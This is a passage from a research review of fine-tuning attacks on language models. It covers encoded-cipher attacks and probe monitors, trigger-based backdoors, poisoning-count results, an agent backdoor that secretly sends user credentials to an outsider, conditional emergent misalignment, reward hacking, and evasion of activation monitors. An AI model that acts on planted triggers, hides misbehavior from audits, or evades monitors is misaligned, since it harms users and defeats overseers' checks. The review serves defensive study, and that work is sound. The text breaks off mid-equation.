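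Refusals in a few encodings might generalize to the rest, much as refusals of some harmful requests generalize to others. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* lists added safety data among the defenses available to providers, but evaluates only methods that detect harmful requests. It is still unknown how well mixing in safety data could protect against an unfamiliar encoding.

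### The CIFR benchmark

The Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), from the same 2025 work, tests whether a defense can stop encoded attacks without hindering legitimate customers. It therefore includes both models fine-tuned with encoded attacks and models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes.

The harmless part has six fine-tuning tasks. They cover general questions and instructions, reasoning about proteins, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The researchers also used distillation to make 57 more fine-tuned models, one for each subject in a standard knowledge test. The harmful part has seven successful attacks, each with its own encoding. The researchers dropped two other encodings because they were too hard for the model to give harmful answers in.

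The data used to develop the defense excludes three of the seven encodings. Two of the three resemble encodings in that data, and the third belongs to a different family. No pairing of an encoding with a harmful request appears in both development and testing. This matters because a detector that recognizes only the encodings it has seen would fail against an attacker who can make a new one.

### How a linear probe works

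A separate model that the attacker has never touched is trustworthy as a monitor for encoded requests, but it may not be able to decode them. The fine-tuned model can decode them, but the attacker chose its training data and may have trained it to misreport their contents.

A probe avoids having to ask either model for its opinion. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, a word or piece of a word. These numbers carry information about what the text means. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and estimates the probability that the request is harmful:

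p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The sum w · h(x) + b is large when the activations point in a direction the probe has learned to associate with harm. The provider picks a threshold and blocks or reviews any prompt that scores above it.

The CIFR researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt in one middle layer, and found that most middle layers worked about equally well. They trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned models, some harmless and some trained with encoded attacks. They consider this variety essential because it forces the probe to find a signal that survives fine-tuning instead of a quirk of one model.

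### Detecting encodings the probe has not seen

The table shows how often each monitor classified requests correctly in the three encodings held out for testing.

| Monitor | Known family, first encoding | Known family, second encoding | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Separate frontier model | 100.0% | 80.7% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
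| Linear probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The moderation service failed almost completely, as expected of a filter that checks text as written. The two language-model monitors did very well on two of the encodings, but they had instructions to reject encoded messages, with examples, so they could succeed by noticing that a message looked odd without understanding it. They did worse on the second encoding, whose output can pass for ordinary text. On a similar encoding from the development data, the separate model caught only 45.8% of requests.

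The probe was the most consistent. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as over 99%, which is true for two of the three new encodings, but the probe scored 96.8% on the third. Its accuracy on the harmless fine-tuning tasks was at least 99.6%.

CIFR leaves some doubt about what the probe detects. All the encoded test requests are harmful, because the researchers chose not to define harmless use of an attacked model. A probe that only learned to recognize encoded text could therefore score well too. Ruling this out would require harmless requests in the same encodings.

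A later experiment makes this explanation less likely. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect requests about chemical and biological weapons in the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the probes on text in five encodings, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a harmless one (50% is guessing). The probes scored around 60% before the model was fine-tuned to learn the encodings. Afterward, the same probes reached about 99% without retraining, compared with 99.9% on plain text.

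The encoded text looked equally strange to a reader before and after fine-tuning, so its appearance can't explain the improvement. Harm became detectable in the activations once the model could understand the requests. This also helps explain why encoded attacks succeed. The fine-tuned model appears to represent internally that a request is harmful but no longer refuses it.

The two studies disagree about what training data a probe needs. In CIFR, a probe trained only on plain text had limited success with new encodings, and adding a single family of encodings to the training data greatly improved its performance. He and colleagues needed no encoded examples from the attacks they tested. Their probes read activations from all layers and combined evidence over many tokens, whereas CIFR's used one layer and one token. The studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on how the probe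 ranks examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. If encoding lowers all the scores, accuracy falls even when the ranking stays the same.

### What detection adds, and what remains untested

Safety data has to cover, in advance, the formats in which a model will need to refuse. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can instead use a probe to check the activations for each prompt as it arrives. The probe has no effect on training, so it doesn't compete with the customer's task for weight in the loss. However, it doesn't restore the model's refusals, so safety depends on the probe catching every harmful request.

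A monitor with a high average score can still make a troublesome number of mistakes. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. He et al. show how much it matters how strict the threshold is. Their method raised AUROC by less than one percentage point over an already strong probe, but improved detection by about 36% when both were limited to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

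False alarms may also affect the customers with the best reasons to fine-tune. He et al. found that their probe did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, such as legitimate discussions among biologists. A company that trains a model for specialists could have many of its ordinary prompts flagged.

Providers can also look for encoded attacks before anyone uses the model. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The add-on correctly reported the missing refusals at least once for seven of nine models trained with encoded attacks, and in 57.8% of attempts overall. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* instead starts from the training data and searches for plain-language text that would affect the model in about the same way. In experiments,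 this search recovered harmful instructions from encoded examples.

The CIFR researchers did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the monitor and tries to defeat it, and He and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. This is the most important gap in the evidence on probes, and it is serious for customer fine-tuning because the attacker's data changes the network whose activations the probe reads. *Neural Chameleons*, a 2025 study by McGuinness and colleagues, reports that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they have never encountered.

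In one CIFR experiment, researchers trained a probe, removed the direction it had used from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this hundreds of times. The first 100 or so directions each identified harmful requests almost perfectly, and later ones stayed better than chance until about the 300th. This suggests that a provider could run several secret probes that rely on different directions. Only an adaptive test could show whether an attacker could suppress them all at once and still have a model capable enough to be worth misusing.

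## 2025: refusing in one setting and complying in another

A model that refuses harmful requests in plain English but fulfils them when they are encoded is refusing conditionally. The difference between the two settings can be much smaller than that. A customer can train a model to refuse a harmful request as usual but fulfil it when the prompt also contains a particular feature, which can be a phrase, a date, a writing style or anything else the model can detect. This feature is called the cue, or the trigger if someone planted it, and security researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor.

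### How a cue removes the conflict

A simplified model shows why a cue matters so much. Suppose that a language model can only refuse or comply, and that all the customer's examples are harmful. Let the log-odds of complying with a harmful request, meaning the logarithm of the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing, be

a + b · c

where c is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is the model's general tendency to comply, and b is the extra effect of the cue.

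If the harmful examples have no cue, c is always 0 and only a matters. The customer's examples raise a and the provider's refusals lower it, so a larger weight λ on the safety data makes refusals prevail. But the two datasets demand different answers to the same requests, and the combined loss can't fall below

−λ · log λ − (1 − λ) · log(1 − λ)

With equal weights this minimum is log 2, or about 0.69.

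Now suppose every harmful example contains the cue and no refusal does. The harmful examples raise both a and b, while the refusals lower only a. Training can therefore make b large enough that a + b stays positive even as a becomes strongly negative. The model then refuses ordinary harmful requests, complies with those that contain the cue, and has almost no loss on either dataset. As with unfamiliar formats, no λ below 1 rules this out.

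*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of training as producing "an explicitly conditional policy". Because the cue almost never occurs in natural text, the easiest way to fit the harmful examples is to link the cue directly to compliance, whatever else the prompt contains. The refusals preserve the model's good behavior when the cue is absent. An attacker can include them in the upload, but a provider that mixes in safety data supplies them anyway.

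### The first test on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023. They added a cue to the requests in their harmful examples, mixed in an equal number of ordinary refusals, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. The table shows the share of answers that received the top harm score, for this model and for the ones they trained without a cue.

| Training data | Ordinary requests | Requests with the cue |
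|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | – |
| Harmful examples only | 91.8% | – |
| Harmful examples and refusals | 23.0% | – |
| Harmful examples with a cue, and refusals | 4.2% | 63.3% |

Without a cue, the conflict between the two datasets left the model partly compliant on all requests. With a cue, the model complied mostly on prompts that contained it. Some of the refusal training probably carried over to those prompts, since the model's 63.3% compliance on them is well below the 91.8% that the harmful examples produced on their own.

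Qi and colleagues ran this test to show how a safety audit could fail. A provider that used only ordinary harmful requests would have measured a rate of 4.2%, which is within the range the original model had scored under different system prompts. But the researchers reported only one cue and one mix of data, so the experiment could not show whether a provider might prevent the behavior by adding more clean data.

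### Counting poisoned examples

Two years later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their largest experiments covered pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included poisoned documents that taught the models to respond to a cue with gibberish. A fixed number of these documents worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

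They then tested whether the same was true of refusal in fine-tuning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and built training sets from three kinds of data:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- harmful questions that contained the cue, with harmful answers

The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. The researchers shuffled the data, trained for one epoch and had GPT-4o judge whether the model complied with new harmful questions. They varied the number of poisoned examples and, separately, the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For each combination they reported the median of five runs.

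Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data. A hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference. The models still refused without the cue and mostly refused when the researchers used a similar-looking one, so the learned behavior was quite specific to the original cue.

One of the poisoned models looked overcautious, refusing 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original Llama. The attack probably didn't cause most of this increase, because a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples refused 29%. Still, a tester who saw only these refusals would have had no reason to suspect that the model complied with harmful requests in another setting.

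Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested two behaviors, complying with harmful requests and, as a harmless stand-in, answering in German when the cue appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama to reach a high success rate, and the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains the model.

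They also searched for formulas that would fit the results. The one for Llama has the form

S = A · n^(−k), with k = r^β

where S is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset, β is the number of poisoned examples, and A and r are constants between 0 and 1. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent k by r, so k shrinks quickly and the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. For a given success rate, the required β grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds three or four to the number of poisoned examples required. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so the exact form means little beyond the range they tested.

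The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" as the amount of clean data grows, but it can differ between attacks. In these experiments, it changed with the model and the learning rate.

The experiment shows that adding ordinary instructions does not dilute the attack, but it does not test what happens when a provider's safety data contains far more refusals than there are poisoned examples. The number of refusals always equaled the number of poisoned examples, so nearly all the extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions. The simplified model predicts that extra refusals would do little as long as none of them contained the cue.

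### Why the number can matter more than the share

Dilution seems as if it should work because a poisoned example in a large file has less influence on the average loss. But a larger file also means a longer job. Suppose that each training step averages the gradients of B examples, with learning rate η, and that poisoned example i contributes gᵢ to the cue's effect b. Over one pass through the data, the β poisoned examples together change b by roughly

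(η/B) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_β)

The number of clean examples does not appear in this sum. Clean data adds steps between the poisoned examples but doesn't shrink the steps that contain them. In a real network, the additional steps may erode the behavior a little, which would fit the weak dependence on dataset size.

A provider could make dilution work by fixing the total number of training steps, so that the model would see fewer poisoned examples as the file grew, but it would also see fewer of the customer's legitimate examples. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, but lower rates also slow legitimate learning.

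Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy*, offer a theoretical explanation based on a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They calculated how strong, and therefore how noticeable, a cue must be when poisoned examples make up a share π of one class. If the neuron uses only fixed features of its input, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the share needs a cue ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn new features, as modern networks do, it develops a detector for the cue, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). The same attacker then needs a cue only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case.

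Experiments on small image datasets supported the prediction that networks that learn features are easier to attack. But the theory doesn't fully account for the findings of Souly and colleagues. It predicts that a smaller share of poisoned data makes the attack somewhat harder, but in their fine-tuning experiments the share barely mattered, even though the cue stayed the same.

### Testing number and share on a tool-using agent

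*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) extended the comparison to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. The planted behavior was a harmful action instead of a harmful answer. When the cue was present, the agent did its assigned task but also sent the user's credentials to an outsider, without mentioning this in its reply.

The researchers fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and benign examples independently. The benign examples served as contrast data, meaning they showed the same kind of work as the poisoned ones but without the cue or the theft. This makes the experiment a closer test of added safety data than one that adds unrelated instructions.

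Pallakonda and colleagues counted the behavior as learned if it appeared in at least 90% of test conversations containing the cue. Below a certain number of poisoned examples, no model learned it, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Above that number, many models did, and using more benign examples did not reliably prevent it.

The share of examples that were poisoned predicted success less well than their number did. The model learned the behavior in 22 of the 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with a share between 35% and 45%. Success tended to rise with the share across the whole range, but one would expect that even if only the number mattered, because adding poisoned examples raises both.

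The benign data mainly affected where the behavior appeared. Among runs that learned it, 31 of 36 with relatively plentiful benign data kept it almost entirely to prompts with the cue, compared with 7 of 27 where benign data was scarcer. The median model that had learned the theft also committed it on 94% of ordinary prompts with the smallest benign set, but on only 0.3% with the largest. In the simplified model, the poisoned examples raise both a and b, and the contrast data brings a back down. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also help a model learn the cue.

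A provider also could not rely on the training loss to tell whether the attack had worked. Four runs on the same mix, differing only in random seed, finished with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

All 161 runs used the same model size, cue and harmful action. Each run lasted two epochs, so runs with more benign data had more training steps. The experiment is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters for behaviors other than refusal, but it can't show how many would be needed for a larger agent or a different action.

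### What dilution can do for a provider

When the harmful examples contain a cue, mixing in safety data still helps the model refuse harmful requests from people who don't know the cue. This matters if an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into an honest customer's data. Safety data offers much less protection when the customer is the attacker, since the customer can put the cue in every prompt.

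Mixing in safety data can also make the provider's tests less informative. If harmful examples without a cue outweigh the safety data, the model complies with ordinary harmful requests, which a standard audit can catch. If the harmful examples include a cue, the added refusals improve the model's score on the same audit but leave the planted behavior in place. A provider that kept adding safety data until its models passed could select for models whose planted behavior the audit misses.

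The results also matter for how providers screen uploads. A rule that rejects a file when more than 1% of its examples look harmful allows 10 such examples in a file of 1,000 and 1,000 in a file of 100,000. If an attack's success depends on the number of harmful examples rather than their share of the file, the rule gives weaker protection for larger files. A provider could instead limit the number of suspicious examples or remove each one it finds. But a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about 1,000 in a harmless file of 100,000, so a strict limit on the number would block many large, legitimate jobs.

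Safety data would directly oppose the attack if it included refusals of prompts that contain the cue. In the simplified model, these examples lower a + b and bring back the conflict that the cue removed. However, the provider would have to know or guess the cue, which could be any of a practically unlimited number of phrases, styles and situations. Unfamiliar formats are also hard to cover, but here the prompts with and without the cue may be almost identical.

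### Larger models and more complex cues

In its summary of the research with Souly and colleagues, Anthropic stresses that the main experiments used simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior, such as bypassing safety guardrails. The fine-tuning experiments do cover bypassing guardrails, but only on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

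Souly and colleagues note that larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a larger model needs more poisoned examples.

A more serious limit is that the cues are simple. A fixed phrase is either in the prompt or not, and an agent can read a date directly. A cue that requires judgment, such as a user's apparent profession or intentions, might take more examples to learn and might also appear by accident in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors require more examples.

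### Weakening the behavior with later training

Clean data weakens the attack more when it comes after the poisoned examples than when it is mixed in with them. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples and refusals at the start of a Llama fine-tuning job and followed them with ordinary instructions. Attack success fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples, far more than many customers upload. A provider could reorder a customer's file in this way, but that might also weaken the effect of the legitimate examples placed first.

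Targeted training can work faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German when the cue appeared and trained them to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. This training stood in for safety training, and none of it was aimed at the cue. About 100 examples reduced the switching rate to below 30%, and similar training on a smaller open model brought it close to zero.

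The order may matter because, in the simplified model, the poisoned examples in a mixed job keep raising a + b while the refusals lower a. Once the poisoned examples stop, further reductions in a also reduce a + b. But the language test may be easier to defend against than a real attack on refusal. A model normally answers German questions in German, so training it to use English produces large gradients. A model with conditional refusal already refuses harmful requests without the cue, so more of the same refusals would change it little.

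Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that some conditional behaviors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave. Souly and colleagues note that these behaviors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

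*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method for removing a planted behavior without knowing its cue. The defender first trains the model to respond to a second cue the defender has chosen, then trains that response away, hoping the original behavior will disappear too. Across 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviors. The others survived fully or in part, or the original cue began to trigger the defender's response instead.

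The second step removed almost all the planted behaviors that survived the first. In the version that trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Even when the model no longer acted on the original cue, some internal signs that it recognized the cue remained. Models with several planted behaviors were harder to clean, and the first step erased only about 36% of those behaviors.

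Huang and colleagues studied the method as a defense for people who download a model that someone else may have poisoned, but a provider could also apply it to a customer's finished model before release. The provider would have to run two more rounds of training for every job and check that the model could still do the customer's task. In these experiments, the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

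## 2026: how clean data can make misbehavior conditional

In the backdoor experiments, researchers chose a cue and put it in every bad example. A model can also learn a cue that nobody chose if the bad examples in its training data share a feature that the clean ones lack. Research from 2026 suggests that adding clean data, the usual remedy for bad data, can help cause this.

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, which *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) defines as harmful behavior in unrelated domains that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the best-known case, researchers train a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also gives dangerous medical advice and praises Nazis, although its training data contains nothing of the kind.

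Researchers usually test for misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers. The misalignment rate, which differs from an attack success rate, is the share of answers that the judge scores as misaligned. Since most of the questions don't ask for anything harmful, even a rate of a few percent is abnormal.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect in GPT-4o to activation patterns that represent kinds of character. The most influential pattern is strongest on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns such characters from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then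 strengthen the patterns for villainous characters, because these help the model predict bad advice, and the model would also take on the characters' other behavior.

### Early evidence for clean data as a remedy

Wang and colleagues also tested how much incorrect data is needed to cause misalignment. They kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding data. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

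Less reassuringly, the toxic-character pattern had already strengthened when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the misalignment rate on the standard questions was still zero.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested mixing in clean data as a defense for providers that sell fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, and mixed in 5% ordinary instructions with good answers. They chose answers that were likely under an aligned model and unlikely under deliberately misaligned ones. They dropped refusals, which had made the models less coherent on general questions, so the added data was not the kind of safety data a provider would use to protect refusal.

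The table gives misalignment rates on general questions and on questions from the same domain as the bad data.

| Bad data | General, nothing added | General, 5% added | Same domain, nothing added | Same domain, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

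The added data cut general misalignment by 94.3% on average and left the trained misbehavior intact. Kaczér and colleagues counted both as successes, because they wanted a defense that would still let a model learn what the customer's data teaches. But the result doesn't show how a model responds to a general question in a setting that resembles the bad data. The researchers averaged over three formats of each question, so these figures can't show whether one format was worse than the others.

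### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such settings directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. OpenAI gave them permission to bypass its safety filters. The chat prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. For most mixtures they trained three models, and they asked each model eight general questions 100 times. They then repeated the questions, using a system prompt to tell the model to format its answer as Python code.

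| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The questions were the same in both conditions, and only the format of the answer changed. A request for Python formatting gives a model no reason to act maliciously. Dubiński and colleagues call misbehavior that depends on such a cue conditional misalignment. With the cue, the models showed the full range of bad behavior that researchers had found in models trained on insecure code alone, including behavior unrelated to code.

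Adding just 10% ordinary chat to a training mix of otherwise insecure code was enough to hide the misalignment on the standard questions, where GPT-4o looked almost perfectly safe. Even models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

The cue was also broad. Wrapping the question in code from a web application raised the misalignment rate, and so did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though by less. Nearly every prompt to a customer's fine-tuned coding assistant would contain such a cue.

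Some individual questions showed odd patterns that are not visible in the average. When a question offered the model a wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. The researchers trained extra models to check whether this was noise, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. A provider therefore can't assume that lowering the share of bad data will improve every behavior.

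Code and chat differ in many ways, so Dubiński and colleagues also tried bad and clean data of the same form. They trained models on recipes in which the seafood dishes contained something poisonous and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the trip in a question about being bored on a trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers more often to questions about the sea, but it gave some to ordinary questions too.

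Wang and colleagues may have got a simpler result because of the kind of clean data they used. They wrote secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests, so nothing in the prompt separated good examples from bad, and the answers conflicted directly, as refusals and compliant answers to the same requests do. In the mixture of code and chat, the coding context separated good examples from bad almost perfectly, so a model could fit all the data by behaving badly only in that context.

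Dubiński and colleagues give a similar explanation. Fine-tuning on bad data changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Clean data counteracts the general change but has much less effect on tendencies tied to contexts it doesn't include. Refusals can fail in unfamiliar formats for the same reason, because the training data didn't cover those formats.

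### Ten thousand clean examples afterward

The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on chat. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times its rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

This effect is much weaker than the one from mixing. With three models each answering eight questions 100 times, 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, and those were mostly to two of the questions. The 6,000 insecure code examples made up more than a third of the data in this experiment, yet a mixture with only 20% insecure code had a much higher rate, 22.3%. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted cues, clean data was far more effective when it came after the bad data than when it was mixed in.

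The remaining misbehavior was hard to remove completely. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 chat examples. Replacing the chat data with Alpaca prompts gave similar results.

Mixing in clean data often eliminates misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduces its rate when a cue is present, so Dubiński and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop doing it. They warn that a developer who tests a model only with standard questions may wrongly think the clean data has repaired it. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% of the time with coding cues.

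They point to a model from a more realistic training process. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had trained this model, which learned to cheat on coding tasks and became broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat prompts, it showed no misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which it acted as an agent.

### Bad examples that work only in a mixture

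In the insecure code experiments, the bad data made models misbehave with or without clean data. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which bad examples had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment used a harmless behavior, answering in German. It builds on *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), which found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In one of that paper's experiments, lists of numbers written by a misaligned model made another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

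Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. Every prompt included the same first name as a cue, and none of the resulting lists contained any German. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for prompts with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked the copies everyday questions.

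| Training data | German answers to prompts with the name |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |

The model trained on the mixture answered in English when the prompt contained a different name or none. The longer run in the second row rules out extra training steps as the explanation. The third row shows that the clean lists had an effect that more poisoned lists did not. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar experiment.

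When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the German rate was zero at the lowest and highest shares and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is less certain than the rise and fall.

The effect depended on the name. When Clarke and colleagues removed names from all the training examples in nine versions of the experiment, the rate of German fell to zero in every version, including some where it had been above 90%.

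The researchers also found the effect in a small image classifier, so it doesn't require hidden signals between copies of a model. They trained the classifier to mislabel some digits when the image had a white patch. The patch also made it mislabel 9.8% of images of the digits they had never poisoned. Adding clean examples of the poisoned digits, without the patch, raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

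### How closely the clean data has to match

The classifier result suggests that the clean data must serve as contrast data, resembling the bad examples but lacking the cue and the bad behavior. Clarke and colleagues tested this in the German experiment by replacing clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca. When they replaced all the clean lists, the German rate was zero. When they replaced half, it fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data alone did not create the backdoor, but it also did not prevent the remaining clean lists from creating it.

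Another experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. The bad examples were low-stakes tasks with answers that did this, under a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary system prompt. In each mixture, 20% of the examples were bad. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions under the grading-script prompt.

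| Clean data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None (bad examples only) | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Math problems | 6.0% |

The untrained model scored 4.3%, so the bad examples alone had done little. Closely matched clean data more than doubled the rate, while math problems did not. The results in between are less certain because the differences are small and the researchers reported each run at its most misaligned point. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's for every mixture.

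Clean data had a more familiar effect when the bad examples were strong enough to cause misbehavior on their own. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 1,500 examples of risky financial advice and, in some runs, added 30,000 general instructions. The ranges cover two runs with the general instructions and two without.

| Training data | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only, no cue | 19.0–25.0% | – |
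| Bad advice, no cue, and clean data | 3.4–6.4% | – |
| Bad advice with a cue, and clean data | 3.3–5.4% | 49.4–54.2% |

The original model's misalignment rate was 4.8%. Clean data almost completely removed the misalignment when the bad advice had no cue, but when it had one, the misalignment remained on prompts with the cue and was kept out of ordinary prompts. The cue was an instruction to be evil, but high rates did not require such an instruction, since an arbitrary label also produced rates of about 40% in runs with more bad advice.

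General instructions were enough here, although they had no effect in the German experiment. The bad advice had already taught the model to misbehave, so the clean data only had to limit the misbehavior to certain contexts.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appears together with the cue (the name), so the data alone can't determine which of them calls for German. Training has to divide the trait between the two. The model uses these quantities:

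- n_p is the number of poisoned examples.
- n_c is the number of clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the cue.
- a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. Both are in units of examples, and neither has the meaning it had in the log-odds model of conditional refusal.

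Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The kind of request and the format of the answer are prominent features of the prompt, so a small change in the weights can link them to a trait. A name is much less prominent, so linking it to a trait takes a larger change.

Let the full strength of the trait be 1, and let x be the part that training links to the task and y the part it links to the cue. Apart from random noise, training makes this sum as small as possible:

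n_p · (1 − x − y)² + (a + q · n_c) · x² + c · y²

The n_p term is the error on the poisoned examples, which shrinks as x and y together approach 1. The x² term is the penalty for linking the trait to the task. Clean examples increase this penalty because they show the task without the trait. The y² term is the penalty for linking the trait to the cue, and clean examples don't affect it because they never contain the cue.

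Setting the derivatives to zero gives

n_p · (1 − x − y) = (a + q · n_c) · x = c · y

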